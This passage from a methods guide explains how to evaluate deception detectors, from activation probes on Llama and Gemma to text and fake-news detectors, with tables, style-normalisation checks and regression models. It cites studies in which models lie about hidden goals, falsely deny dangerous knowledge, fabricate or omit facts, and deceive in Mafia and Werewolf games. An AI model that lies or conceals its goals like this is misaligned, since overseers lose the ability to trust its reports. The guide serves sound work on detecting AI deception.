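The table below shows the results for four of the earlier probes on Llama and for a new one by von Klinski and colleagues. An AUC under 0.5 means the probe tends to rate the truth as more deceptive than the falsehood. The last three columns come from further tests.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
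| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| DolusChat: true and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Answers that share a prompt still differ in more than truth. A flat-earther is supposed to deny that the Earth is round, so after a flat-earther prompt the true answer is unexpected and disobeys the instruction. After the assistant prompt, the true answer is expected and obedient. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUC of 0.99 when both answers came after the assistant prompt and 0.33 when both came after the flat-earther prompt, even though the sentences and labels were the same.

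To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which a possible shortcut points away from the truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points only for wrong answers, nearly all of them answered wrongly. In the next round, the model is more likely to give the false answer than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora, so a false answer matches the character's belief without obeying an order.
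- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the incorrect reply, "[11]", follows it.

On Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one of these tests. They failed the compliance test most often, and the only one that passed it scored 0.00 on persona belief. This pattern was less uniform on the other models. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but 0.17 with the shared persona. Something other than these three shortcuts must have caused the low score, so passing a list of known tests is not enough to validate a probe.

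The new probe's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because its training data included questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, and such questions separate truth from obedience. Its result on the shared personas is better evidence because it had not trained on them. Its average AUC there was at least 0.90 on all three models. It did worst on fictional characters. For example, its AUC on Gemma 3 was 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter stories.

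Giving honest and deceptive replies the same prompt removes only the shortcuts that come from differences between prompts. The DolusChat probe was trained on true and false replies to exactly the same prompts, so it could not learn to recognise the prompt. It held up well with shared personas but scored 0.03 on compliance. In DolusChat, the truthful reply repeats information from the prompt and the lie contradicts it, so the truthful reply may also look like the obedient one.

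A text-based detector would need a different control, because it gives a sentence the same score whatever the prompt. The two answers also differ in tone, which a detector trained on human text could use to separate them. Asked whether the Moon landing was staged, the assistant cites expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist declares it "obvious" that the government faked it. A better match would be a true statement in the conspiracy theorist's voice, for instance about the Watergate cover-up.

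### Ready-made lies and their honest partners

Testers can take some of the lies from existing datasets. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains lies and honest replies by open-weight models. The lies vary in their motive and in their subject, which may be the world, the model itself or something in its context. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four parts of Liars' Bench and added training examples from DolusChat, which has about 65,000 examples split almost evenly between fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

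How well the honest replies match the lies varies from part to part.

| Source | What counts as a lie | Matched honest output |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Persuading the user that the model has a trait it believes it lacks | Good if the model also argues for a trait it believes it has |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender after training to keep it secret | Good only if the same model also makes true denials |
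| Harm-Pressure Choice | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong, in a dangerous context | Good: same format and pressure, but almost no prose |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | Partial: the honest reply is an admission, so the answer reveals the label |
| DolusChat | Contradicting, omitting or exaggerating information in the prompt | Good: same prompt, but not necessarily the model under test |

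Convincing Game and the fabrications in DolusChat are the most useful for a human-trained detector. Omissions may contain no false statement, so they fall outside the definition of a lie used for the four cells. The multiple-choice replies contain almost no text for a text-based detector to analyze.

Harm-Pressure Choice also has doubtful labels. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review the samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and it disputed the supposedly correct answer in 13% of those marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of only 0.77, according to the formula given earlier for label errors (with e as the average of the two rates). The reviewing model makes mistakes too, so label errors may lower the AUC by less than this, but a low AUC on this part is hard to attribute to the detector.

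The results of Moustafa and colleagues show why the matching matters. Their basic probe, reading an early layer of a Mistral model, had an AUC of 0.76 on Convincing Game, 0.64 on Harm-Pressure Choice, 0.40 on Gender Secret and 0.14 on the Knowledge Report. An AUC of 0.14 means that the probe separated honest from deceptive outputs well but in the wrong direction. The researchers infer that the model represents the Knowledge Report's denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The compliance test suggests a simpler possibility. Safety training discourages models from sharing dangerous knowledge, so denying it may look obedient, and a probe that scores obedient outputs as honest would reverse the labels.

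*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares detectors given only the text with detectors also given activations, using four models' replies from Liars' Bench. Access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, and further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the training data. A signal in the activations can evidently be as specific to one kind of lie as a habit of wording is.

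Honest and deceptive outputs can also be matched so closely that no text-based detector could tell them apart. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995.

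In that comparison, the honest and lying texts came from different models, so the probe might have responded to some difference between the models unrelated to honesty. Comparing honest and lying texts from the same model avoids this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUCs of up to 0.997 for telling transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals.

Cooney and colleagues built similar controls into their Gender Secret test. They asked the model 78 questions about the user's gender, which it knew but had learned to deny knowing, and 80 in the same format about things it didn't know, such as the user's age or hair colour. "I don't have any information about that" is a lie in answer to the first set and true in answer to the second. A detector trained on human text and given only this sentence should have an AUC of 0.5. If it scores higher, the tester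 should look for a leak, such as the word "gender" appearing only in the lies.

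## Rewrite all the texts in one style and check what was removed

A tester can build matched honest outputs only with access to the model that lied. With old collections, this is often impossible. A company may have withdrawn the chatbot that gave the saved false answers, and a tester can't get new reviews from the people who reviewed hotels in 2011. The alternative is style normalisation, which means rewriting every text in the test in one style while keeping its claims. If a sales chat, a help page and a traveller's review are all in the same plain prose, a detector can't separate them by polish or layout, so any remaining difference in their scores should come from what they claim.

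But rewriting can itself change a detector's results. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, about a third of the detected lies passed as true after plain paraphrasing alone. A tester therefore has to check that the rewriting removed the signs of authorship and kept the signs of lying.

### Swapping styles to see what a detector follows

To test how much fake-news detectors depend on style, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. Because the same model rewrote both groups, the detectors could not use machine authorship to tell true articles from fake ones. All thirteen detectors tested got worse, one by 38 points.

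They then built a detector, SheepDog, to resist such changes. It starts from RoBERTa, the language model behind several of the detectors described earlier. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in an emotional or sensational tone. The training penalises wrong verdicts and any difference between the verdicts on an article and its rewritten versions. A third penalty trains SheepDog to identify an article's faults, such as a lack of credible sources. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on three news collections.

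| Collection | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, styles swapped | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, styles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

On LUN, whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, RoBERTa's score fell almost to chance. SheepDog's score stayed high mainly because it was trained on rewritten articles. On the swapped LUN articles, it scored 53.3 when trained without the rewrites, but 84.8 without the fault labels. RoBERTa's score fell only slightly on GossipCop, which suggests that a detector's reliance on style depends heavily on its training collection.

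Giving each group the other's style is a harsher test than rewriting all the texts in one style. A detector that followed style alone would do worse than chance, but the swap doesn't show how much signal remains when the styles are equal. The labels also record whether an article is false, not whether its writer lied. Wu and colleagues checked that the sober rewrites kept the central claims, but they report no such check for the tabloid versions. If GPT-3.5 added an invented scandal to a true article, a detector would have been correct to call the result fake.

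### Five ways to even out the style

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model paraphrases every text | Layout, typing errors, much of the wording | Choice of facts, some vocabulary | Little money, but certainty may change |
| People rewrite the texts | Most machine phrasing | Choice of facts, plus each rewriter's habits | Up to about £4 a text, and many rejects |
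| Translation out and back | Idioms and exact phrasing | Order of facts, overall structure | Little money, but pronouns and hedges may change |
| Reduction to a list of claims | Tone and sentence structure | Which facts appear, how many and how specific | Most cues to lying that depend on wording |
| Matching on length and reading level | Differences in those two measures | All other features | Discarded texts, and length as a cue |

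Paraphrasing all the texts with a single model is the most practical choice, but it rarely removes the signs of authorship. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts. Fast-DetectGPT, an authorship detector, had an AUC of 0.95 on the originals and 0.81 on the paraphrases. One rewrite also doesn't make human text look fully machine-written. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which two authorship detectors flagged as machine-written 91–94% of the text that models had generated directly, but only 15–31% of the human text that a model had rewritten.

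Even signs of which model wrote a text can survive rewriting. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of eight models wrote a response. It was right 81% of the time on the originals and 72% after a full paraphrase, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When they also removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, it was still right 56% of the time. It makes sense to choose a paraphraser that wrote none of the machine texts, since a model may leave its own prose almost unchanged.

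People can rewrite texts without adding another layer of machine style, but hiring them is expensive. In a study by Pfründer and colleagues, participants paid £9 an hour took a median of 26 minutes to rewrite one short statement. At that rate, 400 texts would cost roughly £1,600, though plain rewriting should be quicker because those participants were trying to fool a detector. The researchers also discarded 70 of the 293 human rewrites because they tended to drift from the original story. Each rewriter should get texts from all four cells, or one person's habits could end up correlated with lying.

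Translating the texts into another language and back is easy, but it may not change the style enough. Wu and colleagues tested a detector trained with back-translated copies of its training articles. It scored 62 on the swapped LUN articles, compared with 56 for a similar model trained without the copies and 80 for a version of SheepDog built on that similar model.

Reducing each text to a list of claims removes far more than rewriting it in one style, perhaps too much. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), lies made up only about a third of the words in a deceptive statement, so most items on such a list would be true, and no tone or phrasing would mark the false ones. The training data of a detector built on stories also contains no lists. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty, so given bare claims,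 they may only check facts and count every mistake as a lie.

Matching texts on length and reading level can't change any claims, but it leaves most of the style intact. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, could identify with 96.3% accuracy which of four models wrote a response. Asking the models for at most 100 words lowered the accuracy only to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

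Matching texts on length can also remove a real cue to deception. Deceptive statements in *When lies are mostly truthful* averaged 145 words and truthful ones 132, a small but significant difference. Matching machine lies to human lies and machine truths to human truths would preserve this difference, but it would also give the machine's lies a length cue that the model may never have produced.

### Rewrite all four cells

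The same rewriter should process human truths, human lies, machine truths and machine lies, using the same instructions and without access to the labels. If the rewriter processes only the machine text, only that half of the test set will carry traces of its style.

Shill and Nandi show that translating only the machine text can give misleading results. RADAR, another authorship detector, had an AUC of 0.921 on one collection. When they translated only the machine text into another language and back, the AUC rose to 0.956 because the test now compared translated text with untranslated text. When they translated the human text as well, the AUC fell to 0.554, which shows that translation had removed nearly everything RADAR could use.

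The tester should also confirm that the texts changed. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one rewriting tool returned its input untouched in 82% to 93% of cases, depending on the language pair. The amount of change can also differ between cells. *StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) detects machine authorship by measuring how a text's style shifts when GPT-3.5 rewrites it. The tester can quickly spot uneven treatment by comparing the share of changed words in each cell.

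### Check claims, uncertainty and omissions

The next step is to check whether each rewritten text's label is still correct. Dropping a "probably", whether by paraphraser or by hand, can turn an honest answer into a false one. Adding a hedge can turn a firm lie into a vague suggestion.

Both kinds of change happen in practice. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models distort certainty when they rewrite text. Neither a similarity score nor a word count will catch this, because standard measures of similarity in meaning stay high and the length barely changes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was told to make an article "objective and professional". It changed photos of someone smoking marijuana to photos of that person "allegedly" smoking it, and replaced "clearly" with "it appears".

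Good instructions help the paraphraser preserve content. The rewriting prompts in *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of peer review by language models, require the rewrite to keep everything in the original and add nothing. They also ask for about the same length and, unless the rewrite is meant to change certainty, the same level of certainty. When the texts are meant for a lie detector, the paraphraser should see only the text. If it also saw the booking assistant's fact sheet, it might mention the trains that a deceptive reply left out.

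The tester still has to compare the rewritten texts with the originals. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from each version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 found support in 86% to 89% of cases, which leaves more than one article in ten in doubt, and the check didn't cover minor claims. A stricter check lists every claim in the original and marks it as kept, strengthened, weakened or missing, then lists any new claims. People should repeat the check on a sample from each cell. The tester can drop texts that fail but should report how many came from each cell.

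### Try to recover the author

The third check trains a separate classifier on the rewritten texts to tell human from machine authorship. Both groups in the training set need the same proportion of lies, or the classifier could succeed by detecting deception. The tester then runs the classifier on texts that were not in the training set. If the rewriting worked, the AUC should be close to 0.5, though with 400 human and 400 machine texts, chance alone can move it by about 0.04 either way.

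A good starting point for this classifier is a style representation, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same writer, whatever their topic. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, trained one on Reddit comments by five million users. They trained it to produce similar lists for samples that one person wrote at different times and different lists for samples by different people. Features that distinguished human authors from one another also distinguished people from language models.

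To use this tool, the tester sets aside some rewritten machine texts as a reference sample and measures how similar each remaining text is to that sample. The reference texts must be rewritten because paraphrasing weakened the method of Rivera Soto and colleagues, and adding a paraphrased copy of the reference sample restored much of its performance.

An AUC above 0.5 can come from topic rather than style. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) notes that style representations often pick up topic too. If people reviewed hotels in Chicago and the model described hotels in Rome, place names could reveal whether a person or the model wrote a text. The human and AI texts should therefore cover the same topics.

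An AUC of 0.5 may only mean that the classifier is weak. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found that paraphrasing machine text lowered the AUCs of two standard detectors to 0.59 and 0.68, while a style-based detector stayed at 0.99. They did not paraphrase the human text, which makes detection easier than when all the texts are rewritten. Still, the tester should try several classifiers, including a fine-tuned language model, and go by the highest AUC.

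Authorship is harder to identify from short texts. After the heaviest rewriting by Modarres and colleagues, the right model could be identified from 50 words only 22% to 27% of the time, compared with about 50% for whole responses. The author check should therefore use texts as long as those the lie detector will score.

### Confirm that human lies are still detectable

Last, the tester runs the lie detector on the rewritten human truths and lies and compares the AUC with its value before the rewriting. If the AUC has fallen to 0.5, the detector's failure on machine lies is uninformative, because it now fails on human lies too.

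If the detector fails on the rewritten text, the rewriting may have erased the cues to deception, or the new style may just differ too much from the detector's training text. Training a fresh copy on rewritten human statements can help separate these explanations. If the copy detects lies in rewritten statements held out of its training, some cues survived. But the copy is a different detector, so its results don't validate the original.

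The outcomes of the last two checks determine how to read the scores on machine text.

| Can a classifier still identify the author? | Does the detector still separate human truths from lies? | What the machine results mean |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The comparison is usable. If machine lies score no higher than machine truths, they lack the cues that still work on people. |
| No | No | A null result is uninformative, because the rewriting may have removed the cues to lying as well as authorship. |
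| Yes | Yes | Some cues survived, but authorship may still explain differences between human and machine cells. |
| Yes | No | The rewriting failed on both counts, so the tester should try another method. |

This example of the first row uses invented figures. A tester has 200 old human truths, 200 human lies, and 400 saved answers from a chatbot that no longer exists. The chatbot's truths come from help pages and its lies from sales chats, so the two sets are badly matched. One model rewrites all 800 texts.

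| Invented result | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Human truths flagged | 24% | 28% |
| Human lies flagged | 60% | 54% |
| Machine truths flagged | 8% | 27% |
| Machine lies flagged | 36% | 31% |
| Lie detector's AUC on human text | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Lie detector's AUC on machine text | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Author classifier's AUC | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Before the rewriting, the detector seemed to work slightly better on the chatbot than on people. Rewriting shrank the gap between how often it flagged machine lies and machine truths from 28 percentage points to 4, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On the rewritten text, the author classifier did no better than chance and the detector still separated people's lies from their truths, so the first row of the decision table applies. Most of the original gap probably came from the difference between sales chats and help pages.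 If the detector had flagged only 31% of the rewritten human lies, the four-point gap on machine text would have been inconclusive.

### When the style is the sign of lying

The main objection to this method is that style and deception can't be fully separated. Several of the supposed cues to lying, such as hedging or using "I" less, are habits of style. A rewriter that makes these habits uniform removes evidence of lying along with evidence of authorship. In the invented example, the chatbot's sales talk may have been a sign that it was lying, and the rewriting would have removed it.

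The usual reply is that the test then measures only what survives in the content, such as how many checkable details a text gives or which facts it leaves out. This narrower test is still useful. A detector that passes relies on more than tone, so rewriting a lie with a language model is less likely to hide it. If the detector fails, the tester can say that it found no sign of lying in the content of the model's statements. It might still work on their original wording, but only matched outputs from the same model could show whether it does.

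The results on human text give a rough idea of how much the objection matters. In the example, the AUC on human text fell from 0.75 to 0.69. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between truths and lies shrank by about a quarter, from 0.95 to 0.70 standard deviations. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar style. The machine text may have lost a different share, since its lies may depend more or less on style.

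No rewriting instruction can solve the problem completely, because some habits of style also affect meaning. "Probably" is a habit of style, but it also weakens a claim, so the rewriter has to keep it. If a model hedges more than people do, its text will still contain more hedges after normalisation, and a detector that treats hedges as a sign of lying will still give the model's honest answers higher deception scores than people's.

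## Calculate the effect of lying separately from the effect of authorship

Matching and rewriting rarely remove the whole authorship effect. With texts in all four cells, a tester can separate what remains from the deception effect by calculation. The simplest approach treats a detector's score as a sum:

score = a·machine + b·lie + noise

"Machine" is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, and "lie" is 1 for a lie and 0 for a truth. The authorship effect is a, and the deception effect is b. The noise is the remaining variation in scores among texts with the same authorship and truthfulness. If it is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, human truths average 0, human lies b, machine truths a and machine lies a + b. Scores between 0 and 1 usually fit this model better when converted to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

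The table shows AUCs for two imaginary detectors, calculated with the earlier formula, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between two groups' averages. Both detectors score machine text two standard deviations higher than human text on average, but only one responds to lying.

| Groups compared | AUC if a = 2, b = 0 | AUC if a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human lies and human truths | 0.50 | 0.76 |
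| Machine lies and machine truths | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Machine lies and human truths | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Human lies and machine truths | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| All lies and all truths, in equal cells | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The detector in the first column can't recognise lies at all, yet it gets an AUC of 0.92 when the test contains only machine lies and human truths. The detector in the second column does recognise lies, with an AUC of 0.76 on human text and on machine text separately. Pooling all four cells lowers this to 0.69, because a quarter of the pairs compare a human lie with a machine truth, and the lie usually gets the lower score.

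Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is if the cells contain different numbers of texts. If machines wrote 90% of the lies and 10% of the truths, the detector that does not respond to lying would have a pooled AUC of 0.84, even though all four cells contain some texts.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with diagnostic tests. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, consider tests whose results depend on something besides the disease, such as the patient's age. In their examples, pooling patients of all ages makes the test look worse than it is if age is unrelated to the disease. If age is related to the disease, pooling can make the test look much better or much worse. They recommend reporting accuracy within each group and, if a single figure is needed, averaging those results weighted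 by each group's share of the diseased patients.

For lie detection, the weights would be each author group's share of the lies. This weighted average removes the distortion from pooling but can hide that the detector fails completely on one group. A detector with an AUC of 0.76 on human text and 0.50 on machine text would average 0.70 if people told three quarters of the lies.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same four-way split to check whether software that flags abusive comments is biased against comments that mention particular groups of people. Borkan and colleagues compute AUCs within and across groups, and also compare the scores of harmless comments about one group with those of harmless comments about everyone else. Applied to lie detection, this comparison gives the probability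 that a random machine truth outscores a random human truth, which is 0.5 with no authorship effect and 0.92 when a = 2. Borkan and colleagues also show that all their measures can miss a difference in spread when the averages are equal, so plotting the scores in each cell is worthwhile.

### When lying affects machine text differently

The additive model assumes that lying raises the score by the same amount whoever wrote the text. An interaction term drops that assumption:

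score = a·machine + b·lie + c·machine·lie + noise

The deception effect is now b in human text and b + c in machine text. To estimate c, the tester subtracts the gap between human lies and human truths from the gap between machine lies and machine truths. If the four averages are 0 for human truths, 1 for human lies, 2 for machine truths and 2 for machine lies, then c = (2 − 2) − (1 − 0) = −1. This detector gives lies a higher average score than truths in human text, but not in machine text. Its AUC for machine lies against human truths is 0.92, the same as for the detector that did not respond to lying.

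The interaction, c, is hard to estimate because it combines the sampling error of all four cells. With 100 independent texts in each cell, c has a standard error of √(4/100), or 0.20, compared with √(2/100), or 0.14, for the deception effect in machine text, b + c. The 95% margin of error on c is therefore about ±0.4, so the deception effect could fall from 1 in human text to about 0.67 in machine text without a significant interaction. To show whether the detector works on machine text, a tester should report b + c with its margin of error instead of relying on a non-significant c.

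An interaction can also depend on the scale. In the earlier example, where machine wording halved every score, lies averaged 0.275 more than truths for human text but only 0.1375 more for machine text. This interaction disappears if the tester analyses the logarithms of the scores, because halving a number always subtracts the same amount from its logarithm. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls such an interaction removable. No change of scale can remove a reversal, in which lies score higher than truths for people and lower for the machine.

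The AUC within each author group avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is why it was 0.81 for both groups in that example.

### Setting a threshold for each kind of author

A detector may rank machine text well and still give useless classifications, because its threshold suits only human text. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1, and the tester sets the threshold at 1.28 so that the detector flags 10% of truthful human texts.

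| Texts flagged | One threshold (1.28) | Separate thresholds (1.28 for people, 3.28 for the machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Human truths | 10% | 10% |
| Human lies | 39% | 39% |
| Machine truths | 76% | 10% |
| Machine lies | 96% | 39% |

With one threshold for human and machine text, the detector flags three quarters of the machine's honest statements. Raising the threshold for machine text by a = 2 gives the detector the same error rates as on human text. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) describes the same situation in medicine, where test results may shift between groups of patients while the overlap between sick and healthy patients' results stays the same. The test is then equally accurate in every group but needs a different cutoff in each.

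Separate thresholds are easy to use in an experiment, where the tester knows who wrote each text. In practice, someone has to identify the author first. If they mistake a human lie for machine text, the chance of catching it falls from 39% to about 1%. If they mistake an honest machine text for human writing, it has a 76% chance of being flagged as a lie. Many texts also have both kinds of author, such as an insurance claim that a person wrote and a model polished.

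The tester should choose the thresholds on one set of texts and measure the error rates on another, since a threshold fitted to the test set will look more accurate than it is. Each language model may also need its own threshold, because one model's prose may raise the score and another's lower it. No threshold helps if b + c is zero.

### Margins of error when texts share a prompt or a model

The standard errors above assume independent texts, but most test sets contain several replies to each prompt and use only a few models. Ten answers to one question about a noisy hotel room are likely to share details, such as noise from trains, so they provide much less information than answers to ten different questions.

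If every prompt contributes m texts and the scores of texts from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of 200 honest replies, ten from each of 20 prompts, and ρ is 0.3. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The correction raises it to 6.2 points, about what 54 independent replies would give.

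Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version that works for groups of any size. It adds up how scores vary together within each group. On DROP, a reading test for language models that asks several questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

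Drawing more replies from each prompt is therefore a poor substitute for writing more prompts. In one of Miller's examples, answering every question twice reduces the variance by a third, but no number of extra answers could reduce it by more than two thirds. Lowering the model's temperature to get more consistent replies is also a poor solution, because it changes the behaviour under test and, in another of Miller's examples, triples the part of the variance that more sampling cannot reduce.

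With matched pairs, the differences in score still need this correction if several pairs come from the same prompt or from closely related ones.

Texts are also grouped by the language model that wrote them. A thousand texts from three models give a precise estimate for those three, but three is a small sample of language models. With so few, a correction for this grouping is unreliable, so it's better to show each model's results separately. With a dozen or more, the tester can fit a mixed-effects model, which adds a term for each prompt and each language model and estimates how much those terms vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual version assumes the same correlation in every group. Miller's formula doesn't make this assumption, so comparing the two results is a useful check.

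*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar regression on Werewolf, a variant of the party game Mafia in which hidden wolves pose as villagers. The data were 5,404 public messages from 150 Chinese-language games between 12 language models. The regression gave each model its own baseline, adjusted for message length and clustered the standard errors by game. The outcome was how often a message used certain kinds of words, but the same regression would work for a detector's scores.

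Wolves used more words of certainty and more words of uncertainty than villagers, each by about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words. They also used more emotional intensifiers, but almost all of that difference came from one common word, *tai* ("too"). When Cui and colleagues removed it from the dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. The word often appeared in arguments about evidence, as when a wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence".

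The results also depended on the comparison group. Some villagers have special roles, such as the seer, who learns other players' identities and reports them. Wolves used fewer aggressive words than villagers, and the gap nearly doubled, from 0.066 to 0.122, when Cui and colleagues left out all special roles. They describe their findings as differences between roles because they didn't check which messages were lies. They also had no human players, so we can't tell from their data how far the patterns are specific to machines.

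Adjusting for length makes sense when length varies for reasons unrelated to deception. But if lying itself makes a model write more, the adjustment removes part of the deception effect. A tester can run the analysis with and without the adjustment and report both results.

Free software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that clusters errors, corrects for multiple comparisons and estimates how many test items are needed. *ROCnReg* (2020) describes an R package that calculates within-group accuracy and adjusted averages.

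### What the fake-news results show in all four cells

The RoBERTa-Large detector that Su and colleagues trained on human-written articles and ChatGPT-written fakes shows how much the calculated effect depends on which cells are compared. The table gives the share of celebrity articles from GossipCop++ that the detector flagged as fake. As before, the labels mark whether an article is false, not whether its writer lied.

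| | Human | ChatGPT | Change with authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| True articles | 19.09% | 75.76% | +56.67 points |
| Fake articles | 77.97% | 99.88% | +21.91 points |
| Change with falsity | +58.88 points | +24.12 points | −34.76 points (interaction) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true articles that the detector passes and the share of fakes that it flags. A coin flip would get 50%. RoBERTa-Large gets 79.4% on human articles and 62.1% on ChatGPT's. It gets 90.4% when the test combines true human articles with ChatGPT fakes, and 51.1% when it combines human fakes with true ChatGPT articles. The detector and its threshold are the same in all four calculations.

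The choice of cells can determine which detector appears best. The ten detectors that Su and colleagues trained scored between 90% and 96% on true articles by humans and fake ones by ChatGPT, and DeBERTa-Large did best. On true and fake articles that were both by ChatGPT, they scored between 62% and 78%, and ALBERT-Large did best, although it caught the fewest fake articles by humans.

RoBERTa-Large already flagged 76% of the true ChatGPT articles, so the rate for fakes could be at most 24 points higher. The interaction of −35 points is therefore not good evidence that the model is worse at recognising falsity in ChatGPT's prose. A probit scale, which converts each percentage into standard deviations of an underlying normal score, has no such ceiling. On that scale, the gap between true and fake is 1.65 for human articles and 2.34 for ChatGPT's, so the interaction becomes positive. *Modeling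 the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* discusses the same problem in research on how people judge whether statements are true.

If the underlying scores are normal with equal spread, the AUC would be about 0.88 for human articles and 0.95 for ChatGPT's. A higher threshold for ChatGPT's articles could keep the false-alarm rate at 19% while still catching 93% of its fakes. These estimates are sensitive to a few errors. The published percentages fit a test set with 817 ChatGPT fakes, so a 99.88% detection rate probably means that the detector missed only one. With six misses, the gap on the probit scale would be 1.74, hardly larger than for human articles. An AUC computed only on ChatGPT's articles would be a better measure, but Su and colleagues report AUCs only for mixtures of human and machine articles.

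Even a precise estimate of that gap wouldn't isolate the effect of falsity, because ChatGPT also produced the true and fake articles differently. It paraphrased the true ones but wrote the fake ones from headlines and descriptions.

The top row of the table isolates the effect of authorship much better, because each true ChatGPT article repeats the content of a human one. Its 57-point difference is a reasonable estimate of that effect for this detector. To estimate the effect of falsity equally well, Su and colleagues would have needed ChatGPT to write true articles from headlines and descriptions too.

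### A judge that finds human liars more often

A low detection rate for machine lies can lead a researcher to make the opposite mistake and credit the model with skilful deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia. In each game, two of the ten players were secretly mafia and the other eight were bystanders. Each day the players discussed whom to suspect and voted someone out, and each night the mafia killed a bystander.

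For comparison, Kao and colleagues used 28 games between people from *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022). They then had another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript and name the two mafia players. It named at least one correctly in 52.27% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues concluded that language models deceive better than people in such games.

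This design cancels out the authorship effect a within each game because all the players are the same kind of author. A general suspicion of machine prose can't make the judge pick one GPT-4o player over another. But comparing the two sets of games also requires a judge that reads both equally well, because accuracy in the score model depends on the size of the deception effect relative to the noise. If long transcripts doubled the noise, an AUC of 0.76 would fall to 0.64 even if the machine's lies were no better than people's.

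GPT-4o's transcripts were much longer than people's. Its messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's. GPT-4o's games also had more messages, so they totaled about 29,500 words per game, compared with 430 for people's.

The 6.35-point gap between the two detection rates is also too small to support the conclusion. The table shows the results by the number of days the judge could read.

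| Transcript covers | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.43% of 35 | 46.43% of 28 |
| Days 1–2 | 51.43% of 35 | 57.14% of 28 |
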